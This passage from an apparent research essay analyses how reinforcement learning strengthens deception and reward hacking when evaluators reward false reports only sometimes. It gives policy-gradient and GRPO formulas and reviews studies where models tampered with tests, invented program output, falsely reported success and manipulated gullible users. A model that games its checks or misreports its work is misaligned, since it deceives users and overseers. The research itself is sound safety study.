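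When both planets gave rewards 25% of the time, the models rarely switched planets after a loss. At the least random setting, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. In at least 90% of these runs, the model chose the same planet at least four times out of five. When one planet gave rewards 75% of the time and the other 25%, DeepSeek switched after 2% of losses, Gemini after 1% and GPT-4.1 after 10%. At the most random setting, Gemini switched after 51% of losses and earned about a third less reward, while DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 still rarely switched.

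Humans can behave very differently from the language models. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025) describes a task in which the correct option always gave a reward, the other never did, and the two swapped from time to time. People switched after 96% of unrewarded choices, and macaques after 71%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the language models', because a single unrewarded choice is much stronger evidence of a change when the option has always been rewarded before.

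The models also lost little reward by rarely switching. When the two planets were equally good, the choice between them made no difference, and when one was better, the right policy was to stay with it. The models usually found the better planet, and in their better settings they earned about 73 or 74 rewards per 100 trials, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing it. The planets never changed, so the experiment could not show whether the models would have noticed if the gold had run out. The models also had to answer with a single character, which left them no room to reason about the list first.

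Wang and colleagues fitted a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule to language models' choices. The typical learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.33, and the models almost always picked whichever planet had the higher value. This rule predicts the opposite of the partial reinforcement extinction effect. With a learning rate of 0.2 and an alternative valued at 0.25, a learner would start to prefer the alternative after 7 unrewarded choices if its original option had always been rewarded, but after only 4 if it had been rewarded half the time. The fit does not show that language models would do this, because a simple running average and a more sophisticated inference can produce nearly the same choices while the odds of reward stay the same.

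In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 trained further on human choices from 160 psychology experiments. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Over 32 runs, Centaur moved only weakly towards the option that had become better. In some runs it settled on one option early and never left it, and in others it switched back and forth as if at random. The original Llama 3.1-70B came closer to a normal reversal.

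Centaur's failure to switch is surprising because it predicted an adaptive learner's next choice better than Llama did when it could see that learner's real history. But a model can do well on that task just by predicting that the learner will repeat its last choice, since most choices are repeats. When the model has to continue from its own choices, the same strategy makes it keep repeating them. Its failure to switch may therefore come from imitating sequences of choices and depend little on any estimate of whether the reward has stopped.

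Card-sorting tasks, in which the correct rule changes without notice, also show some persistence. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the remaining mistakes came more often from sticking to an old rule than from carelessness.

None of these experiments tests the partial reinforcement extinction effect. To do so, researchers would have to give a model one history in which a choice was always rewarded and another in which it was rewarded half the time, stop the reward in both, and count the choices until the model switched. No published study appears to have done this. The test would require few resources, and the theories predict clearly different results. A model that counts misses should switch after one or two misses following continuous reward, and after about seven following 50% reward. A model that follows the fitted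 Rescorla–Wagner rule should take longer to switch after continuous reward than after 50% reward.

### Persistence in the weights and persistence in the prompt

Even a clear result would apply only to what a model infers from the history in its prompt. A language model can also persist in a behavior because training has changed its weights, so that it tends to give a certain answer whatever the prompt contains. Starting a new conversation removes the history but leaves the weights unchanged, so persistence from training remains until further training changes them.

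Animals seem to adapt both by changing the connections between neurons and through ongoing neural activity, and it is hard to tell from behavior alone which one keeps a rat running down an alley with no food in it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes experiments by Hattori and colleagues on animals learning a task in which the better option kept reversing. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while adjustment within a session depended on ongoing activity in the same region.

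The two explanations are easier to tell apart in a model being trained. A model that learns from separate programming tasks usually starts each one with a fresh prompt, which contains no record of earlier false reports being accepted or rejected, so it cannot count rejections across tasks. If infrequent reward makes its deception more persistent, policy-gradient updates must have stored the extra persistence in its weights. By contrast, an agent that sees the verdict on each attempt during a long session can keep count. If about one in ten of its false reports has been accepted so far, it has a 39% chance of seeing the next nine rejected even if the evaluator has not improved, so nine rejections in a row give it little reason to conclude that lying has stopped working.

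## How reinforcement learning treats deception that pays off only sometimes

When a model learns from separate tasks, the effect of occasional rewards on deception depends on how an average round of training changes the weights. If the model has only two possible answers, we can calculate that change in a few lines of algebra.

### The expected update

Suppose the model answers deceptively with probability *p* and honestly with probability 1 − *p*. (In earlier sections, *p* was the probability of reward.) The log-odds of deception are then *L* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). *L* is 0 when the two answers are equally likely, about −2.2 when *p* is 10%, and about −4.6 when *p* is 1%.

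After each answer, policy gradient changes *L* by an amount that depends on the answer's advantage, *A*:

- after a deceptive answer, *L* rises by η(1 − *p*)*A*
- after an honest answer, *L* falls by η*pA*

Here η is the step size, and a negative advantage reverses the direction of either change. Let *D* be the average reward for deceptive answers, *H* the average reward for honest ones, and *b* the baseline. Weighting each change by how often the model gives that answer, the expected change in *L* is

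*p* × η(1 − *p*)(*D* − *b*) − (1 − *p*) × η*p*(*H* − *b*) = η*p*(1 − *p*)(*D* − *H*).

The baseline cancels, leaving the reward gap, *D* − *H*, multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*). Deception becomes more common if the gap is positive and less common if it is negative, and the change is faster when the gap is larger. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model gives the two answers equally often, and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same one.

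Suppose deceptive answers earn a reward 5% of the time, and honest answers only 3% of the time because the task is hard. The gap (deceptive minus honest) is +0.02, so deception becomes more common even though it usually fails. If the evaluator is much easier to fool and rewards 30% of deceptive answers, but also rewards 60% of honest ones, the gap is −0.30 and deception becomes less common. The table assumes that η is 1 and that the model starts by deceiving half the time.

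| | Deception pays 5%, honesty 3% | Deception pays 30%, honesty 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | +0.02 | −0.30 |
| First expected change in log-odds | +0.005 | −0.075 |
| Share of deceptive answers | Rises to 90% in about 660 updates | Falls to 10% in about 44 updates |

The formula has no term for whether the schedule is partial or continuous. If the evaluator rewarded every deceptive answer and 98% of honest ones, the gap would again be 0.02, and the expected change would be the same as in the 5% case.

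Other changes to the rewards also affect training by changing the gap. Penalizing deception when the evaluator catches it lowers *D*. If both answers stop earning rewards, the gap and the expected change are both zero. If the model can predict which evaluators it will fool, it faces separate choices, each with its own gap.

### Does rare reward leave deception weak?

If the reward for honesty stays the same, a lower payoff rate makes deception grow more slowly or shrink, so the expectation that rare payoffs build weak dispositions is partly right. In the opening example, a model that has failed a programming task earns nothing for admitting it, so the gap in average reward between a false report and an admission equals the payoff rate. With η at 1, false reports would rise from 1% to 50% of the model's answers in about 110 updates if the evaluator accepted all of them. The same rise would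 take about 1,080 updates if the evaluator accepted one in ten and 10,800 if it accepted one in a hundred.

With enough training, though, all three models would end up giving a false report almost every time. In this simple setup, any positive gap leads to that result, so when reward is rare, deception develops slowly but eventually becomes just as common. Deception stays uncommon if honest answers get more reward or if training stops early.

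A third possibility is that developers penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, usually in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty pulls the log-odds back towards their original value, *L*₀, with a force of β*p*(1 − *p*)(*L* − *L*₀), where β is the penalty's strength. This balances the effect of reward when

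*L* = *L*₀ + (*D* − *H*) / β.

If the model originally deceived 10% of the time and β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.02 would raise deception only to about 12%, a gap of 0.1 to 23%, and a gap of 0.3 to 69%. So under a KL penalty, a small reward gap does produce a weak disposition to deceive.

A different argument for weak dispositions comes from shard theory. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, peligrietzer imagines someone who loves studying maths and takes ketamine before an evening's study. Enjoying the drug reinforces taking it, but the person also learns that it ruins the study session. Their established interest in maths then stops them from taking it again, because a single reinforcement has created only a weak tendency to do so. Similarly, a model with a strong disposition towards honesty might try a lie, receive a reward, and still avoid lying afterwards.

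The argument adds to the two-answer model the idea that one experience can both reinforce an act and teach the learner what the act leads to. peligrietzer proposed testing the argument with a game-playing agent but had not done so at the time of the discussion. The argument also works best for a single reward. If the model keeps lying occasionally and the gap is positive, each further reward strengthens the tendency to lie, so the established disposition has more to outweigh.

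Honesty probably earns the least reward on hard tasks, so a small payoff rate is most likely to be enough to favor deception there. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in games that offered a way to cheat. Most of them cheated more as the games became harder. This fits the formula, but the tests measured the behavior of models that had already been trained, so they cannot show that training rewards caused it.

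### How GRPO magnifies rare rewards

So far, the advantage has been the reward minus a baseline. Standard GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, σ. As Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain, if *k* of the *G* answers in a group earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, then

σ = √(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*.

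When one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The rewarded answer's advantage is therefore 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.9.

| Rewarded answers out of 16 | Advantage of each rewarded answer | Advantage of each unrewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. If only one answer succeeds, it gets nearly four times the advantage of a success in a group where half the answers succeed. A false report therefore has a large effect on training when it is the only accepted answer to a hard task.

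The division also magnifies the average effect of a small gap. In the case where deception pays 5% and honesty 3%, a model that deceives half the time earns a reward on 4% of its answers. In a very large group, σ would be √(0.04 × 0.96), or 0.196, so GRPO would scale the gap up from 0.02 to about 0.10. Other schedules give different results:

| Deception pays | Honesty pays | Reward gap | Gap after division by σ |
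|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | +0.02 | +0.10 |
| 52% | 50% | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| 100% | 98% | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| 30% | 60% | −0.30 | −0.60 |

Dividing by σ changes how fast training shifts toward the winning answer, but not which answer wins, because it never changes the sign of the gap. Deception in the 30% case initially shrinks about six times as fast as deception in the 5% case grows, compared with 15 times as fast without the division. Dividing by σ also makes a gap of two points matter more when rewards are very rare or nearly certain than when about half the answers earn one.

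Groups of practical size magnify rare rewards somewhat less. With 16 answers and a 4% chance of reward, about 52% of groups contain no reward and have no effect. Averaged over all groups, the scaled gap is about 0.07 instead of 0.10. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves a related result for groups with both rewarded and unrewarded answers. On extremely hard prompts, GRPO severely underestimates the advantage of a rewarded answer, because a single success raises the group's measured success rate above the true rate. In a group of 16 with at least one success, the measured rate is at least one in 16, however low the true rate is.

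Some developers leave out the division by σ, in a variant called Dr. GRPO. According to calculations in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this reduces the advantage of a lone success nearly threefold in a group of eight, and about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. Using the solve rates of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that very easy and very hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. Honest answers earn least on the very hard problems.

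### Random errors by the evaluator

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar formula to find out how much error in the evaluator training can tolerate. They sorted a model's possible solutions to a task into good and bad ones, and described the evaluator by two rates. Its true positive rate is the share of good solutions it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of bad ones it accepts. The difference between the two rates is called Youden's index, *J*. If *p* is now the probability of a bad solution, GRPO changes it at the rate

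d*p*/d*t* = −η(*J* / σ)[*p*(1 − *p*)]².

This is the two-answer formula, where *J* is the reward gap in favour of good solutions and is divided by σ, as in GRPO. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) appears twice because the equation describes changes in the probability itself, which are slower than changes in the log-odds when the probability is near 0 or 1.

The threshold is where the true and false positive rates are equal. Bad solutions eventually disappear if the evaluator accepts good solutions more often than bad ones, however small the difference, and take over if it accepts bad ones more often. Errors that leave *J* positive therefore slow learning without changing its outcome. Halving *J* roughly doubles the training needed.

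Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They used unit tests to judge each program and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
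| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results clearly support a change of direction at *J* = 0. They are weaker evidence that errors affect only the speed of learning, because training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models with noisier evaluators were still behind. The fall at *J* = −0.1 was also much larger than the gain at *J* = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written longer answers, which automatically scored zero if they exceeded the length limit.

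When Rad and colleagues add a KL penalty to the equation, the sharp threshold disappears, and the share of bad solutions settles at an intermediate level that depends on *J*. They left this penalty out of the experiment.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) examine when the result holds in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of evaluator errors. The result assumes that the evaluator's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so the model cannot make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. If the model can learn to produce a feature that fools the evaluator, the evaluator's false positive rate rises during training, and a low initial error rate offers little protection. Gupta and Joshi consider the lack of a comparable theory for these exploitable errors the largest gap in the field.

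Deception usually breaks this assumption, because a false report of success is more likely to fool an evaluator than an admission of failure. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 5% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 60% of correct answers, 5% of false reports and no admissions of failure. Honest attempts then earn a reward 3% of the time and false reports 5%, as in the first example. The evaluator is far more likely to accept a correct answer than a false report (*J* is 0.55), but deception still grows because the model cannot choose to be correct. If the evaluator accepted 5% of all wrong answers, including admissions, honest attempts would earn a reward 7.75% of the time and deception would shrink.

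Gupta and Joshi also found that random errors can lower a model's final performance when the amount of training is fixed or there is a KL penalty. Models differ in how well they tolerate these errors. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a maths test when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though *J* was still 0.4.

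A model's existing tendencies can matter more than the rewards. Completely random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on the same test by 21 points, and researchers still disagree about why. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so unusual properties of that family could skew the overall findings.

### A shortcut that pays part of the time

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) test partial payoffs most directly, in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers. The evaluator accepted every correct answer, but in some runs it also accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write a short program and then make up its output.

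When the word always earned a reward, this habit became dominant. Qwen solved 0.6% of new problems, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate evaluator, and OLMo solved 2%, compared with 93.5%. When the word earned a reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, neither model exploited the error, and both learned almost as well as with an accurate evaluator.

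In this experiment, a less reliable reward produced less of the behaviour. The reward gap probably explains this. The models began by getting about 20% of problems right, so even a shortcut that worked 50% of the time initially earned more than an honest attempt. But honest attempts improved with training, and once a model could get more than 80% of problems right, even a shortcut that worked 80% of the time earned less. The 50% shortcut lost its advantage much earlier, before it had become common. Gupta and Joshi's related explanation is that answers containing the word were wrong too often to compete.

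The same payoff could have a different effect on tasks the model cannot learn to do. Honest attempts would never earn as much reward as a shortcut that worked half the time, or even one time in twenty.

### Cheating that returns when honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, varied how much reward honest work could earn. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. The models could interfere with the tests used to judge their programs, though the prompts did not suggest it. Both models went through the same three stages, and the pattern held across five runs of each.

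In roughly the first 10 updates, the models often tried to cheat, but most attempts failed because their programs still didn't pass the tests they had altered. Over the next 15 or so updates, they cheated less and tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to cheating with a method that worked, and it soon became their main strategy. By the end, Phi cheated on 99.9% of test problems when it had the chance, and Llama on 78.9%. Without the chance to cheat, Phi solved only 1.2% and Llama 1.9%. Versions trained with no way to cheat solved 15.2% and 6.8%, respectively.

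Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest solutions earned so little reward. To test this, they first made the problems easier. Phi then kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. They also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, with limits from 50 down to 10 out of 256 answers. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating returned in both models. This is good evidence that the low reward for honesty contributed to the return of cheating, because the limit reduced that reward without making cheating easier.

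The reward gap explains the main rises and falls in cheating. Cheating declined at first because failed attempts earned less than honest ones. Once the models found a reliable method, cheating earned a reward nearly every time, while honest solutions still rarely did. But the two-answer formula treats cheating as a single behaviour with a fixed payoff, and here cheating included several methods that failed and one that worked. A rare method can work very well even when the average payoff for cheating is low.

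The models cheated less when cheating failed and more when it started to work. This may look like the persistence of partially rewarded behaviour, but the models didn't keep cheating through a long period without reward.

### Cheating that is rare at first

The starting value of *p* matters too. In the two-answer model, deception that starts at 0.1% of answers takes more than nine times as many updates to reach 50% as deception that starts at 1%, for the same reward gap. In practice the difference can be larger, because at 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 answers would contain a deceptive one for training to reinforce.

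*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a few examples can provide this starting point. The models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by interfering with the check. When eight models went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and first trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including about 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. After this imitation, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to between 80% and 90%, and it exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated at all.

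The 1.2% is the share of examples that contained cheating, not how often cheating was rewarded. Successful cheating earned the full reward every time, which is a continuous schedule in the terms of animal research. The study therefore gives no direct evidence about deception that works one time in twenty, but it does show that reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating from a very low starting rate when the reward is reliable.

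Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the proportion of cheating examples mattered or only the amount of training. They gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each, with cheating in 5%, 10% or 20% of them. All three models began cheating later with 5% than with the higher proportions. In Llama-3.2-3B, cheating eventually reached about 80% whatever the proportion, so the proportion affected only how quickly cheating rose. In Qwen2.5-3B, cheating levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples contained it, and at roughly 45% to 52% with the higher proportions.

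Finally, the researchers removed all the cheating examples before the imitation stage and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Cheating stayed near zero, although it would still have earned the full reward. The model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

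## When the model can predict which evaluators will be fooled

Whether deception is rewarded can depend on the evaluator, just as it depended on the programming language in an earlier example. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users reward harmful answers and give nothing for sensible ones, while the other 98% do the reverse. Across all users, harmful answers are then rewarded 2% of the time. If nothing in the conversation reveals which kind of user is asking, the model can't predict when a harmful answer will be rewarded, and the schedule is partial. If the model can recognize the 2% by how they write, a harmful answer is always rewarded when given to them and never when given to anyone else.

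| What the model does | Share of answers rewarded |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible answers | 98% |
| Gives everyone harmful answers | 2% |
| Gives harmful answers only to the 2% | 100% |

Only a model that can tell the users apart can follow the third policy. Without that ability, the model's average reward gap is 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training removes the harmful answers. A model that can tell them apart faces a gap of −1 with 98% of users and +1 with the other 2%. A penalty for drifting from the original model gives little protection against the +1 gap. At the strength used earlier (β = 0.1), a model that began by giving the 2% harmful answers 1% of the time would end up doing so more than 99% of the time.

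### A signal for when reward is available

In discrimination training, an experimenter rewards a behaviour only while a signal is present. Herbert Jenkins and Robert Harrison published a well-known example in 1960. Some of their pigeons could get grain by pecking a key while a 1,000-hertz tone sounded, but never in silence. Other pigeons heard the tone throughout training, so they couldn't use it to predict when pecking would be rewarded.

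Jenkins and Harrison then stopped the grain and played tones of several pitches, mixed with periods of silence. The first group pecked mostly during the original tone and tones close to it in pitch, and very little during silence. The second group pecked about equally during tones of every pitch.

For the first group, extinction therefore depended on whether the tone was on. In silence there was almost no pecking left to extinguish, because the birds had already learned that it earned nothing. When the tone sounded, they began pecking at close to their trained rate and stopped only as their pecks went unrewarded. Going unrewarded in silence during training had not stopped them from pecking when they heard the tone. Similarly, a model that has learned to deceive only careless evaluators could look honest with careful ones, and many more tasks from careful evaluators might do little to change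 how it treats careless ones.

These birds received grain at irregular intervals while the tone sounded and none when it was off, so they were on a partial schedule only during the tone. Applying the findings on partial reinforcement requires the reward rate while the signal is present, not the overall average.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that a language model can learn this kind of discrimination. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developers had already trained to behave safely, in four simulated settings.

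| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants approval for something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | To say it had succeeded, ignore the error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to do something risky | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users did it |
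| Politics | A user asks about a political issue | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Other language models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct or GPT-4o-mini rated each reply on a 1-to-10 scale from the user's point of view. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They trained the model on both and repeated the process with the updated model.

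The training method was Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. Like the policy gradient in the previous section, KTO makes well-rated answers more probable, but it is a different method. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and three sizes of another model, Gemma-2, also learned it.

At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users non-gameable. Short profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while answering the other 98% appropriately. It treated gameable users about as badly when they were 2% of the population as when they were a much larger share.

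Williams and colleagues suggest why in a post about the study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*. They argue that the number of gameable users in the training data matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its text being about Paris. The two-answer formula is consistent with this, provided the model treats the two groups separately. A reliably rewarded answer needs about 110 updates to rise from 1% to 50%. If only 2% of conversations are with gameable users, those updates take about 5,500 conversations, but the end point is the same.

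Adding safety data helped little, reducing harm only slightly in some settings. The data came from two public collections of examples of harmless behaviour and made up 75% of the training data in some runs. It did make the model look safer on standard tests. One test measured the share of unfinished sentences for which the model produced at least one toxic completion. This was 12% for the original model, 18% after therapy training with only gameable users, and 4% when that training included safety data, although the model still encouraged users' harmful plans. After training with 2% gameable users it was 10%, so this test would not have revealed that the model was targeting those users. One would expect these results if the harmful behaviour depends on a cue that neither the safety data nor the test contains.

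The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the weakness into both the users' profiles and their ratings, which made the cue unusually clear. Real users who reward bad advice may be harder to recognise. The researchers also never stopped rewarding the harmful answers, so the study doesn't show how long the behaviour would persist without reward.

### How reliable the cue must be

The researchers also tried other cues, with half of the users gameable. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target them faster than it had from descriptions of gullibility. The researchers suggest that those descriptions may have made the model more careful at first. When the opening messages differed only subtly, the model struggled to tell the groups apart in a single exchange but managed it with two. When the openings were identical,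 the model had to judge from the user's next reply, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

These results don't show that a weak cue would be enough when gameable users are rare. Suppose 90% of gameable users have some trait, and so do 5% of the others. If half of all users are gameable, about 95% of people with the trait are gameable, and harmful answers to them get high reward on average. If 2% are gameable, only about 27% of people with the trait are, and a harmful answer to one of them gets less reward on average than a sensible one. With the rewards in the opening example, targeting increases average reward only if more than half of the people who show the cue are gameable. Williams and colleagues similarly note that the 75% and 20% would probably change with the proportion of gameable users.

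The model also needs some information about its evaluator. Chatbots that remember past conversations have it, but a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll distinguishes the weaknesses of particular people from those everyone shares. Developers can withhold information about individuals, but a model can learn about shared weaknesses from the feedback alone. In the booking setting, for example, no user could see that the booking had failed, so the model needed no cue about the user to falsely report success, and reinforcement was close to continuous.

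Later work partly supports this account. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that ordinary users could spread false information through a model's answers with a small amount of malicious feedback. This supports the claim that a few rewards can be enough, but the false information reached all users, not only those who had rewarded it. One study that Gupta and Joshi review gave AI judges eight biases. Models in training exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task.

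### Random errors and regular ones

People who study AI risk disagree about how much evaluators' mistakes matter. Some point out that neural networks can learn well from data in which most of the labels are wrong, and doubt that a minority of mistaken ratings would do much harm. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, reply that human errors are regular and predictable, so a model that learns from human ratings will learn the errors too and may come to produce answers that exploit them.

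There is strong evidence, within limits, that networks tolerate mislabelled training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The best network still recognised about 91% of new digits. Since some random labels are right by chance, about 11 in every 101 labels were correct, against about 10 for each wrong digit. The errors were spread across the wrong digits, so the correct label remained slightly more common than any other.

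The number of correct labels a network needed rose with the amount of noise. With 10 random labels for every correct one, it needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy. With 50, it needed about 10,000. The networks also tolerated errors that favoured particular wrong digits, as long as the correct label was still the most common. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain networks become as accurate as possible even if nearly 90% of the labels are wrong, when there are ten classes and each is equally likely to be mislabelled as any of the others.

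In all of this work, labelling errors could depend only on an image's true class. If an annotator mislabels a random tenth of all sevens, every style of seven is still usually labelled correctly. If the annotator instead always reads sevens with a crossbar as fours, and those make up a tenth of all sevens, the error rate is the same, but a good network will learn to call them fours.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) tested errors of this second sort with a small network and artificial data in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. When the errors were spread evenly over ten classes, the network tolerated error rates up to about 90%. In the worst case, when the errors fell on the examples that should have been easiest to classify, accuracy dropped significantly at rates of only 10% or 20%. Errors on borderline examples, where human mistakes seem most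 likely, did less damage.

These experiments all used a fixed set of examples, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own and can produce more of whatever the evaluator wrongly accepts. Egashira and colleagues saw this in a run on their arithmetic problems where the evaluator accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about the fiftieth update, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers because the model had learned to be approximately right, and accuracy then stopped improving. When they halved the accepted range, keeping only one side of the correct answer, the evaluator made fewer errors at the start but the models ended up worse.

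The researchers also alternated the faulty evaluator with an accurate one. In the milder cases, using the accurate evaluator on every tenth update restored most of the lost accuracy. The models usually kept the feature that fooled the faulty evaluator and learned to combine it with correct answers. They couldn't tell from the problems which evaluator would judge the answer, so the best policy was to satisfy both. A deceptive report can't usually be combined with an honest one in this way.

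Regular errors are not always exploitable, but even those that aren't can harm training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), by Zhu and Kang, used a model's own wrong answers as the reference answers for some maths problems. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with no safe threshold. Even when every reference was wrong, the loss was about 9 points on one test and 11 on another, far less than the near-total collapse in the "python" experiment. A wrong reference answer rewards one particular mistake on one problem, so the model has no general trick to learn. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links the difference in tolerance of errors between Qwen and Llama models to how well each already suits the task.

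The evidence for tolerance therefore covers errors that the model can't predict or cause. The reply is right that other errors have different effects, but the evidence for this comes mostly from experiments in which researchers planted the weakness.

### How often real errors are unpredictable

The analogy with partial reinforcement applies when the model cannot tell from what it sees whether deception will be rewarded, and cannot remove that uncertainty by changing its answer. This happens, for example, when an evaluator checks one report in ten at random. The analogy does not apply if the evaluator never checks reports longer than two pages, because the model can learn to avoid checks by writing longer reports.

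Many of the errors that researchers have found in real evaluators have an identifiable trigger. Gupta and Joshi collect several examples.

| Evaluator | Error | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based maths checkers | Of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct | Mostly language, format or notation |
| One maths checker | Accepts answers that are off by one | A correct answer of 10,000 or more |
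| Software tests | Accept a program fix known to be wrong on 28.5% of tasks | Gaps in what the tests cover |
| Llama-3-70B as a judge | Accepts 80.6% of wrong answers on average | A lone symbol or a stock opening phrase |

The first row is about rejecting good answers, which does not reward deception. The last row comes from a deliberate attack, and its figure varies greatly between judges; for OpenAI's o1 it is 6%. Human errors probably follow patterns too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a training method that uses features such as answer length to estimate the chance that a human preference is mistaken, instead of assuming the same chance everywhere.

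An evaluator's error can have a specific trigger and still be unpredictable to the model. A model can't predict where the gaps in the tests for its program are if it can't see the tests, or which annotator is careless if its answers go to one of several. In both cases the reward is intermittent for the model. Training may make the reward more predictable as the model learns which programs tend to pass, but it may not. When one set of Python tests wrongly accepted some programs, the share of rewards from such programs did not grow over 800 updates.

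Audits usually measure how often an evaluator errs, but seldom whether the model being trained could have predicted the error. Nobody yet knows, therefore, what share of rewarded deception follows a truly partial schedule, in which the model can't predict when deception will be rewarded. Purely random errors are probably a minority, but hidden tests and unknown annotators are common, and a model is most likely to encounter such a schedule there.

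## When deception is sometimes caught and penalised

In most of the examples so far, an evaluator that caught a false report gave it no reward. Developers can also penalise a caught report, scoring it below an answer that earns nothing. In people, a missing reward and a penalty have different effects. Pineño (2004), in *Differential Effects of Nonreinforcement and Punishment in Humans*, trained people with two cues, each rewarded on only some trials. People kept responding strongly to the cue that led to a neutral outcome on the remaining trials, but responded much less to the one that led to an unpleasant outcome.

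In policy-gradient training, a missing reward and a penalty differ only in degree. Subtracting 1 from every reward also lowers the baseline by 1, so the advantages stay the same. A penalty matters only because it lowers the reward for caught lies relative to other answers. In the opening example's group of twenty answers, the evaluator gave 0 to the nine false reports it rejected. If it gives each of them −1 instead, the group average falls to −0.4, so each of the ten honest admissions has an advantage of +0.4 and each rejected report has −0.6. The accepted report still has the largest advantage, +1.4, but the average reward for false reports has gone from 0.1 above that for honest admissions to 0.8 below it, so on average training now favours honesty.

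### The break-even detection rate

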